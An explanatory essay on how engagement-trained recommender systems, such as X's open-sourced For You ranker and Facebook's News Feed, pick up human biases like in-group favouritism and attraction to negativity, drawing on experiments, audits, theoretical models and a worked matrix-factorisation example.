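# How recommendation models learn to exploit psychological traits and biases without being told to

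## How a recommender ranks posts by predicted reactions

A recommender chooses and orders items for each user, such as posts on a social network, videos or products in a shop. Large recommenders usually work in two stages. A fast stage picks a shortlist from all the available items, then a slower model, the ranker, scores the shortlisted items and puts them in order. The scores are mostly based on engagement, which means any recorded reaction to an item, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share or the seconds someone spends looking at it. A user's behavioural trace is the stored record of their past engagement, and engineers train the ranker on the traces of all users together.

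A cognitive bias is a regular tendency in attention or judgement that can lead people to react in ways they wouldn't choose on reflection. For example, people may slow down to watch a quarrel. Because these tendencies are regular, they help make reactions predictable, so a model trained to predict reactions will learn them even if its builders don't know about them.

The For You feed on X (formerly Twitter) is a good example of how such a system works, because the company has published much of the feed's code. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, hosts it on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a repository named x-algorithm. The first release came in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and fuller ones followed in May and August. The repository's explanatory README file, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), describes what happens each time someone opens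 the feed.

### From a user's history to a shortlist

Home Mixer, the component that runs the whole sequence, first loads the user's recent engagement history, the accounts and topics they follow, and a record of what the feed has already shown them. Candidate posts then come from two sources. Thunder, a store of recent posts that X keeps in memory, uses a simple lookup to find posts by accounts the user follows. Phoenix, the machine-learning part, uses embeddings to search the whole stock of posts for ones that might suit the user from accounts they don't follow.

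An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a user or an item. One network in Phoenix turns the user's features and history into an embedding, and another turns each post into one. To compare a user with a post, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products (the dot product). If the lists had only two entries, a user at (0.8, −0.3) and a post at (0.9, 0.1) would give 0.72 − 0.03 = 0.69. The same user and a post at (−0.2, 0.7) would give −0.16 − 0.21 = −0.37, so the search would favour the first post. Real lists are longer, and even the small model that X released in May uses 256 entries.

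Training sets the numbers, and no engineer decides what any entry stands for. Some combination of entries may come to track a property of posts, such as whether they are about football or whether people argue in the replies. A property that the model comes to represent this way, without anyone defining it, is called a learned feature. A hand-made feature is an input that an engineer defined and named, such as the age of a post.

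Before scoring, filters remove duplicates, posts past an age limit, the user's own posts, posts they have already seen, paywalled posts they cannot open, and posts from accounts or with keywords they have blocked or muted.

### From the shortlist to a score

The ranker in Phoenix is a transformer, a type of neural network that takes in a sequence and computes how much each element should draw on the others. X's engineers ported it from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company had released earlier, which has led to some confusion about whether a chatbot judges the posts. *x-algo*, an outside programmer's analysis of the May code, reports that the ranker receives little more than hashed identifiers for the post, its author and the user, along with a list of what the user did with earlier items. It never receives the post's text. (A hash function turns an identifier into a position in a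 large table, where the matching embedding is stored.) On that account, if the ranker captures that a post provokes people, it has to do so through the pattern of who reacted to what.

The model outputs a probability for each of a set of actions. The README lists 15: like, reply, repost, quote, click, click on the author's profile, watch the video, expand the photo, share, dwell (pause on the post), follow the author, mark as "not interested", block, mute and report. The number differs between versions of the code. *x-algo* counts 19 in the May release, and there were more by the end of the year.

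To learn these probabilities the model needs labels. A label is the outcome a model is trained to predict, for instance whether this user replied to this post, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The usual method penalises each prediction with the formula

loss = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

where y is the label and p is the probability that the model gave. If a user did reply and the model had put the chance at 2%, the loss is about 3.9; had it said 20%, the loss would be about 1.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, over a vast number of such cases so that the total falls. Nothing in the formula records why the user replied.

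The probabilities then go into a single sum:

Final score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions such as likes and reposts carry positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The formula leaves out some details of the code. *X Algorithm Scoring*, which reproduces the scoring file, includes an added offset and a check on whether a post qualifies for the video weight.

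Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, gives the weights he found in a release from late 2026 as 0.708 for a like, −55.72 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Suppose two posts are scored only on likes and "not interested". Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of "not interested", so it scores 0.0708 − 0.0557 = 0.0151. Post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.02% chance of "not interested", so it scores 0.0354 − 0.0111 = 0.0243. B ranks above A even though it is half as likely to be liked. When a rare action has a large weight, small differences in its probability can decide the order, so the ranking depends heavily on how well the model predicts things that users almost never do.

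Finally the system sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones, and makes a last check for deleted posts, spam, violence and gore.

### What engineers still write by hand

X's engineers state in the README that they "have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". The code shows that this is not literally true, but the change from the older Twitter system is large. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter post on the May release, describes hundreds of hand-engineered features in the older system, spread across services that different teams had built over a decade.

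Removing "most" heuristics, or rules written by a person, leaves some in place. One of them reduces the score of repeated posts by the same author. The code multiplies each score by (1 − floor) × decay^position + floor, where position counts how many posts by that author already rank higher. With a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.2 (invented values), an author's highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the next keeps 60% and the one after that 40%. The ranker can't learn that a third post in a row from one person is tiresome, because it scores each post without regard to the others in the batch, so someone has to add a rule for this afterwards.

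Another rule multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a fixed factor. Engineers also write the filters by hand and choose which actions the model predicts.

Grox, a separate service, does examine the content of posts. It has classifiers for spam, for a post's category and for breaches of the platform's rules, all of which use categories that people chose. By late 2026 its output may affect the ranking. Mick reports that X now tags posts that press people to reply, share or click, and that a tagged post is supposed to lose the points for those predicted actions. He cannot confirm that the penalty is live because one switch is missing from the public code. This is one commentator's reading, done with the help of the AI model Claude, and it deserves some caution.

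All of these act on the score from outside the ranker or remove posts, so X could still claim that the ranker's own inputs are free of hand-made features. That is nearly true. *X just open sourced its algorithm* notes that the May code still gives the model one such feature, the age of a post in 60-minute buckets. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* also finds a step in the Phoenix path that guesses the viewer's gender, a category defined by an engineer, and attaches a confidence score to the guess. The presence of this step does not establish that the ranker's predictions depend on it.

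The README's narrower claim, that there is no manual feature engineering "for content relevance", holds up better. The system learns from engagement histories which posts suit which users, and this is the part where a bias could get in unnoticed.

### What X has published

Reports that X has "published the weights" are easy to misread because engineers use "weights" for two things. The action weights are the multipliers in the scoring formula, a few dozen numbers that people set. A neural network's weights are its parameters, a very large set of numbers produced by training.

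X's May README gave the formula without the action weights, and the August release added them, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which cites TechCrunch. The weights have changed since. Mick traces the weight on "not interested" through five values between August and his latest reading, from −43.2 to −55.72, so any account of what the formula rewards needs a date.

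X has not released the trained parameters of its live ranker. In May it released a small pre-trained model with two transformer layers, along with sample sports posts that are enough to check that the code runs. The engineer who writes the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale calls this model a toy and says the production model is "almost certainly an order of magnitude larger on every axis". *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists the live parameters among the things X held back, together with the way it builds each user's action history. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a note from a German media research institute, also complains that the training data and the final model are missing. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported in August that X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict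 whether a post breaks the rules, to stop people gaming them.

Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check whether the public code matches what runs on X's servers, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports a more modest step that X described in August, in which outside researchers got early access and trained and ran the Phoenix scorer on their own. This is good evidence that the code works but weak evidence of what the company's own copy has learned, since a model trained on different data ends up with different parameters.

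This gap matters because the model's learned features are in its trained parameters, which the training data shapes. A reader of the repository can find out what the ranker is trained to predict and roughly what goes into it, but not whether the live model has formed anything like a representation of outrage.

### What "without being told" means

The ranker's inputs are identifiers, past actions and a few extras such as post age. It is trained to predict several yes-or-no outcomes, and it scores each post with a weighted sum of those predictions. A recommender exploits a bias "without being told to" in the sense that its inputs, training objective and scoring formula include no variable for outrage, envy or a taste for conflict.

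Suppose many users tend to reply to posts that insult their own side, so their histories contain many such replies. When a new insulting post appears, early replies come from users with these histories. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to predict a higher chance of a reply from similar users, because this reduces the loss. The post's score rises for those users, more of them see it, and their replies become part of the behavioural trace. No step requires a concept of an insult, either in the code or in anyone's mind.

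People still chose which reactions the model predicts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reports that the formula Twitter published in 2023 apparently left out dwell, or pausing on a post. It describes the omission as a good thing, because predicting such implicit actions would favour "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". Pausing while scrolling is automatic behaviour, done quickly and with little deliberation, so a label built from it records what catches the eye whether or not the person is glad to have seen it. The 2026 list of predicted actions includes dwell. An engineer who adds it trains the model to predict what makes people stop, without having to specify what that is.

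Engineers can also name a property later in order to demote posts that have it. In X's late-2026 code, Mick found a rule that would cut the score of some posts from strangers by 70% for what X calls "negativity". X had built the rule but left it switched off. It would apply to posts with more than 7 reposts per 100 likes, or with far more link clicks than usual. These are rough signs of negativity at best, since a cheerful post that people want to pass on could also meet the repost threshold.

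### Predicting, representing and changing

Discussions of recommenders often run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

One claim is that the ranker predicts reactions caused by a bias. The predictions are easy to test by holding back part of the record during training, then comparing the model's probabilities with what users did. Testing whether a bias caused the reactions is harder, because the record doesn't show why users reacted. A reply from someone stung by an insult and a reply from an expert correcting a mistake both get the label 1, so the claim also needs psychological evidence from another source.

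A stronger claim is that the model represents the property that triggers the bias, meaning that something in its embeddings tracks, for example, hostility towards the other political side. Good predictions do not show this, because a ranker could predict well by learning that a certain user always replies to posts from the same dozen accounts, without representing hostility. To support the claim, a researcher would have to find a component that varies with hostility across many authors and topics, and then show that changing it changes the predictions.

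Whether a recommender changes a person's attention, mood or opinions is a separate question, which can only be answered by comparing the effects of different feeds. A recommender doesn't need to represent what triggers a person to change them, since a feed that contains more hostile posts for any reason might have the same effect. A ranker might also predict a tendency almost perfectly without changing it. If a user replies to twice as many quarrels in June as in January, the user may have become more quarrelsome, or the ranker may have become better at finding quarrels the user would always have joined. The record of replies fits both explanations equally well.

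## How human biases enter the training data

Engineers who train a ranker on behavioural traces, which are records of what people did, usually hope to learn what people want. This relies on the assumption of revealed preference, that a person's choices are evidence of what they prefer. A stated preference, by contrast, is what a person says they prefer when asked.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, show how the assumption fails with an imaginary "smart pantry" that records what its owner eats and reorders to match. The owner never runs out of milk. They also have a weakness for Doritos, which they used to control by buying a few small bags at a time. The bags empty quickly, so the pantry orders larger ones and then more of them. The owner ends up eating far more than they want to, even though the pantry correctly predicts what they will eat throughout.

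The empty packets in a pantry show what its owner ate but not the decision to buy small bags, which is also behaviour and a better guide to what the owner wants. Recommenders have a similar problem because people scroll, pause and tap thousands of times for every deliberate decision about how they want to use a platform.

### How haste changes what a click records

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, work this out for one cognitive bias, the tendency to favour people from one's own group. They draw on psychological research in which people show more of this bias when they act quickly than when they deliberate. Their formula gives the probability that a user engages with a post:

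P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b·g)))

Here u is how much the user values the post on reflection, and g is 1 if its author is in an out-group and 0 if the author is in the user's own group. The strength of the bias, b, is larger when people act fast. The logistic function around these terms turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

Suppose an own-group post has u = 1 and an out-group post has u = 1.5, so the user would rather see the out-group post. If the user chooses with some care and b is 0.1, the out-group post has an effective value of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 and a 79% chance of a click, against 73% for the own-group post. If the user is scrolling fast and b is 0.4, the out-group post's effective value drops to 0.9 and its chance of a click to 71%, so a ranker that sorts by clicks puts the own-group post first. The order flips once b passes one third, even though the user's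 preferences haven't changed.

The formula wrongly favours out-group posts that the user would rather not see. With u = −1 and b = 0.4, an out-group post has an effective value of −0.6 and a 35% chance of a click, while an equally unwelcome own-group post has a 27% chance. The error matters in practice because people click on far fewer than half the posts they see, and since the formula has no constant term, any click rate below 50% implies a negative u. Subtracting the bias (u − b·g) would penalise the out-group at every value of u. The verbal argument still holds with that change, but the printed equation supports it only for posts that people are more likely than not to click.

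The paper's measure of bias in a ranking also needs a correction. Agan and colleagues write it as the average position of own-group posts minus that of out-group posts, with position 1 at the top. This becomes more negative as favouritism grows, but their inequalities have it rising. They evidently mean the out-group average minus the own-group average, which is how many places lower out-group posts sit on average. They predict that this gap is smallest in a ranking by true preference, larger in a ranking by deliberate clicks and largest in a ranking by hurried clicks.

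Ranking can also turn a slight bias into a large gap. A ranker estimates the click rate of a new post from people's reactions to similar ones, so if users clicked less on some out-group posts, it can predict fewer clicks for all of them. Sorting by these predictions then discards the size of the differences. Suppose a recommender has 42 films, half of them recommended by members of the users' own group, and nothing else to tell them apart. If it predicts that users will choose 19.1% of the own-group films and 18.2% of the others, it puts all 21 own-group films first. A difference of 0.9 percentage points in the predictions becomes an average gap of 21 places. Other information about the films would reduce this gap, because a popular out-group film could then rank above a dull own-group one.

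### Films recommended by strangers

To control haste directly, Agan and colleagues recruited 981 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They offered each participant 42 films, three to a screen, with real reviews. Each review appeared below the first name and initial of a supposed recommender. The researchers assigned these names at random from a list that signals race and gender, so the names were unrelated to the films' appeal. Participants picked four films and received a link to watch one of them.

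The researchers told about half the participants that they had only five minutes and that this was not much time, and showed them a clock that ran in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, which the instructions described as plenty. The rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average and the others 5.7, so the conditions differed more in pressure than in time spent.

A recommender counted as own-group if the name matched the participant's race or gender. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film with an own-group name, from a base of about 18% for out-group names. For unrushed participants, the paper's text gives a gap of 1.4 points, but its regression table gives 0.9, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the table's figures, rushing increased the bias by 2.1 points, a difference that is significant at the 5% level.

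A second experiment with 753 white men did not repeat the result. Their preference for own-group names was 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 points when unrushed, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. The experiment had little chance of detecting a small effect, because about 85% of the films these men saw counted as own-group. Still, only the first experiment provides evidence that haste increases the bias in people's choices.

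For each experiment, the researchers then trained one recommender on rushed choices and another on unrushed choices, using data from 70% of the participants, and tested both on the remaining 30%. In the first experiment, the model trained on rushed choices ranked own-group films 2.7 places above out-group films, compared with about 1 place for the model trained on unrushed choices. In the second, the gaps were 3.3 and 1.9 places, respectively.

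The second pair of numbers is odd because the rushed men had shown no more bias than the unrushed ones. Agan and colleagues explain that a model removes noise by averaging over similar cases, so researchers can detect a bias that is hidden in the raw choices. They support this with a simulation using samples of 100, in which the average p-value for a difference between groups falls from 0.370 for raw clicks to 0.080 for predicted clicks.

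That explanation is only partly convincing. A simple linear model with group membership among its inputs reproduces whatever average difference between the groups its training data contain, including one that arose by chance. Its predictions vary much less around that difference than the data do, so the gap looks statistically reliable whether or not people were biased. The films experiment used a random forest, a more flexible model that combines many decision trees, but it can fit chance patterns too. The out-group films do end up lower on the list, which would matter to anyone whose recommendations were on it. But the ranking adds little evidence about the people who made the choices beyond the choices themselves.

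The researchers also gave their recommendation model the race and gender of both the participant and the person supposedly making the recommendation. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a bias from people's choices when the relevant category is one of its inputs. A model without that input would have to infer the category from other data. Agan and colleagues think this is easy with the amount of data platforms hold, but they did not test it in this experiment.

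A third experiment, with 757 white men, tested how a biased list affects people's choices. All the men were rushed. Half saw the films in random order, and the rest saw them ranked by the model trained on the second experiment's rushed choices. That model placed own-group films about 8 places higher. The men favoured own-group films by a statistically insignificant 0.9 points with the random order and by 3.6 points with the model's order. People tend to start at the top of a list, so the men who saw the model's order met fewer out-group films early on. If a company trained its next model on these choices, the training data would show a stronger preference for own-group films than the men had shown when the order was random.

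### Two rankings on Facebook

The laboratory experiment had clean controls but used a made-up task, so Agan and colleagues also audited two of Facebook's rankings. News Feed orders posts, many of them from a user's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. Respondents to a separate survey of 300 people said they think more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. If haste causes the bias, News Feed should show more of it than People You May Know.

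Between March and October 2020, interviewers met 662 Facebook users in the US over Zoom and asked them to share their screens. Each user rated the first 60 posts in their feed from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while the interviewer noted the apparent race of each person who had posted. Of these users, 436 did something similar for their first 60 friend suggestions.

Facebook placed posts by people of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher (standard error 0.21) than other posts the user had rated equally for how much they wanted to see them. A one-standard-deviation increase in that rating raised a post by 1.69 positions, so the effect of shared race was about 70% as large. Shared race also raised a post's chance of appearing in the top ten by 2.2 percentage points, from a base of around 17%. Users' ratings hardly differed between posts by people of their own race and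 posts by others.

Friend suggestions showed no sign of favouring users' own group. They ranked the out-group an estimated 0.24 positions higher, with a standard error of 0.22, and the researchers could rule out an own-group advantage larger than 0.19 positions.

They repeated the audit in India with about 200 users, defining groups by religion (Hindu or Muslim). News Feed again ranked own-group posts about 1.1 positions higher, with a standard error of 0.40, but these posts were not reliably more likely to reach the top ten. For friend suggestions, the estimated own-group advantage was 0.15 positions, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of up to 0.84.

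| | News Feed: own-group advantage in positions (standard error) | People You May Know: own-group advantage in positions (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| US, by race | 1.19 (0.21) | −0.24 (0.22) |
| India, by religion | 1.11 (0.40) | 0.15 (0.35) |

The argument depends on the difference between the two columns. If we treat the estimates as independent, which is only roughly right because many of the same people supplied both, the US difference is 1.43 positions with a standard error of about 0.30. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. The Indian difference is 0.96 with a standard error of about 0.53, just short of the usual 5% significance threshold. The Indian audit therefore supports the News Feed result more strongly than it supports the difference between the columns.

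It is unclear whether haste explains the contrast. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in other ways and that they can't inspect either one. They tested one other explanation, that Facebook promotes posts by relatives, who are usually of the same race. When they asked some users how they knew each poster, the advantage for same-race posts remained among posts by non-relatives. Closeness between friends is harder to rule out. If people tend to see their same-race friends more offline and message them more, Facebook might rank those friends' posts higher for reasons unrelated to hurried clicks.

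Among the paper's US users, own-group members wrote 44.7% of the posts that users rated highest, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed and 59.9% of the ten that users had most recently reacted to or commented on. The researchers interpret the rising shares as a "double penalty", in which a biased feed adds to users' own bias. However, their summary table, which covers only posts by people, implies an own-group share of about 63% for the first ten. The 50.5% must come from a different count, so the three shares may not be comparable. The interactions also came from only about 100 users. The regression results are much stronger evidence.

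### Negative words and other attractions

Favouring one's own group is one of many biases that could affect engagement data. Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks*, trace such biases to the way people learn from others. People learn a great deal by watching others but can't attend to everyone, so they prioritise information that is prestigious, comes from their own group, or is moral or emotional, abbreviated as PRIME information.

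In small communities, people probably benefited from copying a successful hunter or paying attention when someone broke a rule. A recommender that ranks by engagement changes these conditions by learning what attracts attention and supplying more of it. Moral outrage may then fill a feed because it draws reactions, whether or not it tells readers anything useful about their community. Users may also come to believe that other people are angrier or more extreme than they are.

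The account synthesizes earlier research, so it explains how the process could work but doesn't measure how often it happens. It does add to *Automating Automaticity*, which describes people acting in haste. A person could attend to moral and emotional posts deliberately and still be relying on a habit better suited to a village than to a feed of strangers.

The American news site Upworthy used to test several headlines for the same story by showing them to visitors at random and seeing which drew the most clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed roughly 105,000 of these headlines, which visitors saw more than 370 million times and clicked 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it.

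The 2.3% increase is relative to the existing click rate. Visitors clicked on about 1.5% of the headlines they saw, so a negative word would raise that to a little under 1.6%, or one more click for about every 2,800 views. No reader would notice this difference in their own behaviour, but over millions of views it is regular enough for a ranker to learn.

Because the story stayed the same and each visitor was shown a headline at random, differences in clicks reflect the headlines rather than the stories. However, editors wrote the headlines, and one containing "worst" might also be more specific or more surprising than the others. The experiments show that headlines with negative words attract more clicks, but not whether readers were glad they had clicked. Someone who opens a story about a disaster may want to know about it. Finding out whether the effect works against readers would take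 a separate measure, such as a question afterwards.

### Longer sessions and less satisfied users

Time spent is a common measure of engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show why it can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness, although time spent seems harder to misread than a click because people can leave whenever they like.

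Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the current item, while "system 2" looks ahead and weighs whether staying is worthwhile. The user sees items one at a time. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness". If it does, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to leave.

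System 2 gains an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. A visit then falls into two stretches. At first the user is interested, for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. Then interest ends, but impulse may carry the user on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the stretches together gives:

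Average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform can measure the length but not the value. Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and the platform gradually shifts towards more moreish content while everything else stays the same.

| Moreishness (p) | Average items per visit | Average net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
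| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would have a negative value, so system 2 decides not to open the app. From the platform's side, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and it would explain why a heavy user might be the one who announces they are deleting their account.

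The warning signs before that point are hard to interpret, because a rise from 10 to 19 items could also happen if the content had become more interesting. With p at 0 and q at about 0.947, visits would average 19 items and be worth 38 to the user. The platform would see the same average length whether the user's benefit had fallen from 20 to 11 or risen from 20 to 38.

In the model, problems can also arise without impulse, because engagement can favour content that holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item, such as a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If more tempting items are also more enjoyable, the user's benefit can rise at first as content becomes more tempting and fall only later, so a platform that removed everything tempting could leave its users worse off.

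Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform use small surveys to find out which situation it is in. The platform could ask people how many items they had wanted to see and compare that with the number they saw. In the example with p = 0.9, users want 10 items and see 19. The surplus of 9 equals p/(1 − p), so the platform can work out that p = 0.9. It could also check whether people are more satisfied after longer visits. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

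The paper is theoretical and does not fit its model to any platform's data. The model leaves out how past use changes a person's tastes, and it assumes that people can judge in advance what a visit will be worth to them. It also defines "net value" from system 2's point of view. The paper presents this as a choice of perspective, and readers who think that impulses are as much part of a person as plans will find this measure one-sided.

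### Working back from behaviour to wishes

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors generalise from these cases by distinguishing prediction, which means predicting what someone will do, from inversion, which means inferring a mental state that the data don't record. They compare inversion to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can convert that time into a distance only because physics describes how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Engineers need a comparable theory of how people come to click before they can infer preferences from clicks.

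More data of the same kind does not correct for human bias. A longer record of what someone eats would help a smart pantry predict how fast the Doritos disappear, and it would order them with more confidence.

The essay proposes comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. For example, commenting on an article takes more thought than clicking on it. Where the two diverge for some type of content, automatic behaviour may be distorting the data. A calculation with the formula from *Automating Automaticity* shows a limit of this method. Suppose a ranker has learned that an out-group post has a 71% chance of a quick tap and a 79% chance of a considered response. Undoing the logistic function gives effective values of 0.9 and 1.35. These fit a post with a real preference of u = 1.5 and biases of 0.4 and 0.1, but they fit equally well with u = 1.8 and biases of 0.5 and 0.25. The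 gap between the two behaviours therefore shows that a bias exists, but not how large it is or how much the user really values the post.

More generally, the essay argues that data on more and less automatic actions describe only the range they cover, so predicting what a person would choose on full reflection requires a mathematical model of how bias fades with deliberation. Most psychological theories predict the direction of an effect, for example that haste increases stereotyping, but few predict its size.

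Platforms can compare people's behaviour with what they say they want by asking them. Surveys are too expensive to run for every post, but a platform could survey a small sample, learn which kinds of users and posts show a gap between the two, and apply the correction to everyone. The essay illustrates how users differ with 50-year-olds who regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and 18-year-old athletes who mind much less.

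Ludwig and Mullainathan co-wrote two papers that differ on whether correcting this bias requires data on group membership. *The Inversion Problem* treats the audit of News Feed as a reason to collect the race or religion of the people who post, because the ranking is biased along those lines. Agan and colleagues argue that a platform could correct the bias without that data. A ranker can penalise out-group posts only if its existing inputs let it infer who belongs to which group, so a correction trained on the same inputs could also find the bias. That seems right in principle, but it depends on having enough survey answers about the affected posts, and on those answers being better than the clicks.

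Engineers have been able to correct for at least one bias in click data. People click on the top results of a search partly because those results are at the top, whatever their quality. Researchers measured this habit by tracking users' eyes, and engineers could then discount clicks on high positions when they trained search rankings, without needing to know everything a searcher was thinking.

### Whether people say what they want

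All of these corrections assume that a considered answer is closer to the truth than a click, but people may flatter themselves when asked. Someone may tell an interviewer that they want more foreign news and then scroll past it every day, and the scrolling may reflect their preference better than the answer does. The temptation to give a respectable answer is especially strong on questions about race.

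Agan and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that users had disguised their preferences. They did not tell users that the audit concerned race, and when they asked 50 of them at the end what the study was about, nobody mentioned race or discrimination. They argue that to hide a bias, users would have had to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group over 60 posts. And if users had been disguising their preferences, this should have produced an apparent bias in friend suggestions, but none appeared.

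The first answer is reasonable. The second overstates how hard hiding would be, because a user who rated each out-group friend slightly generously while an interviewer watched the screen would shift the averages without keeping count. The comparison with friend suggestions is weaker than it looks, because for those the interviewers instead asked how familiar the user was with each person, and people have little reason to be embarrassed about that answer. Politeness could therefore have distorted the ratings of posts without affecting the ratings of suggestions.

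The films experiment avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on stated preferences. It compares choices made under pressure with choices made at leisure, and in the first experiment the pressure alone increased the bias. This is the paper's best evidence that recorded choices reflect something other than settled preferences, but it is a single positive result that the second experiment did not reproduce.

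Fast choices aren't always worse, either. *The Inversion Problem* acknowledges that automatic responses can beat deliberate ones when someone has had plenty of practice in a predictable setting. A user who skips a colleague's holiday photos in half a second may have learned over years that those photos don't interest them. If the same user later rates the photos 5 out of 7, the rating may reflect courtesy more than interest.

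Evidence that doesn't depend on a conversation with a researcher would help settle a particular case. Some behaviour is deliberate, like buying the small bags of Doritos. People mute accounts, set time limits and delete apps, often when no post is in front of them. When such choices agree with a person's survey answers but conflict with their scrolling, the scrolling seems to be less reliable evidence of what they want. When the survey answers conflict with everything the person does, it makes sense to doubt the answers.

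Even with a trustworthy survey, someone would still have to decide whose judgement counts. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, describe the difficulty as a conflict between two facts, that people make mistakes and that they want different things. Deferring to people's behaviour respects their different preferences but leaves their mistakes uncorrected. Steering everyone towards one supposedly better choice addresses the mistakes but assumes that the same thing is good for everyone. A platform that corrects its training data faces the same choice each time it decides that a group of users' clicks didn't reflect what they wanted.

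## How a model forms features that nobody specified

A ranking model trained only on who reacted to what can learn numbers that separate quarrels from calm posts, even though no column in its training data marks a post as a quarrel. The simplest model in which this happens is matrix factorisation, an older technique built on the same dot product that current systems use to match users with posts.

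### How errors move the numbers

A table can record users' reactions to posts, with a row for each user and a column for each post. A cell holds 1 if the user reacted to the post and 0 if they saw it and didn't react. Most cells are empty because most users never see most posts. Matrix factorisation gives each user u a list of numbers p and each post i a list q, and estimates each cell as their dot product, q·p.

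Simon Funk, a programmer who helped to popularise the method, explained it in reverse in Piatetsky-Shapiro's *Interview with Simon Funk* (2007). Multiplying one column of numbers by one row fills a whole table. The task is to choose the column and row that bring this table as close as possible to the real one.

Training goes through the known cells one at a time. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, give the steps. The model computes its error, e = r − q·p, where r is what the user really did, and then adjusts both lists:

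q ← q + γ(e·p − λq)

p ← p + γ(e·q − λp)

Here γ sets the size of each step, and λ pulls every number back towards zero so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in the data. If a user reacts to a post more than the model predicted, the user's list and the post's list move towards each other. Two posts that attract the same people therefore keep moving in the same direction.

Koren and colleagues first subtract averages, because some films tend to get high ratings and some people tend to rate harshly. In their example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* rates 0.5 above that, and a critical user called Joe rates 0.3 below it, so the first guess for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. The dot product models only the difference between this guess and the actual rating. Koren and colleagues call the film and user adjustments "biases", a term unrelated to cognitive bias here.

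When Koren and colleagues fitted such a model to Netflix's ratings, the first factor (one of the numbers the model learns for each film and each viewer) ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious films with strong female leads. The second ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. Nobody had given the model genre labels. People who knew the films came up with these descriptions by looking at where the model had placed them, and Koren and colleagues warn that other factors may be impossible to interpret.

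### Four users and four posts

A small invented table shows how the same process can pick out quarrels.

| User | Political quarrel | Football quarrel | Calm politics | Calm football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mean is 0.5, so subtracting it turns every 1 into +0.5 and every 0 into −0.5. Each user and each post starts with a single small random number, which is 0.1 for A, 0.2 for the political quarrel and −0.1 for the football quarrel. The example uses γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.

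For A and the political quarrel, the model predicts 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 where the target is 0.5, an error of 0.48. The post's number rises to 0.2048 and A's rises to 0.1096. For A and the football quarrel, the model predicts about −0.011, so the error is 0.511. The football quarrel's number moves from −0.1 to about −0.094, towards the political quarrel's. The only similarity between the two posts in the table is that A reacted to both.

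B's reactions push in the same direction. So do C's and D's once their numbers are negative, because a negative error times a negative number is positive. After many passes, the numbers settle at about 0.71 for A, B and the two quarrels, and −0.71 for C, D and the two calm posts. Each product is then +0.5 or −0.5, and adding back the mean reproduces the table exactly. (Another random start might swap all the signs, but the predictions would be the same.) If λ were 0.1, the products would settle at +0.4 or −0.4, and the model would predict 90% and 10% instead of 100% and 0%.

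The factor doesn't depend on topic. If the politics posts happened to start with higher numbers than the football posts, training would shrink the difference, because that difference would lead the model to predict different reactions to posts that people react to in the same way.

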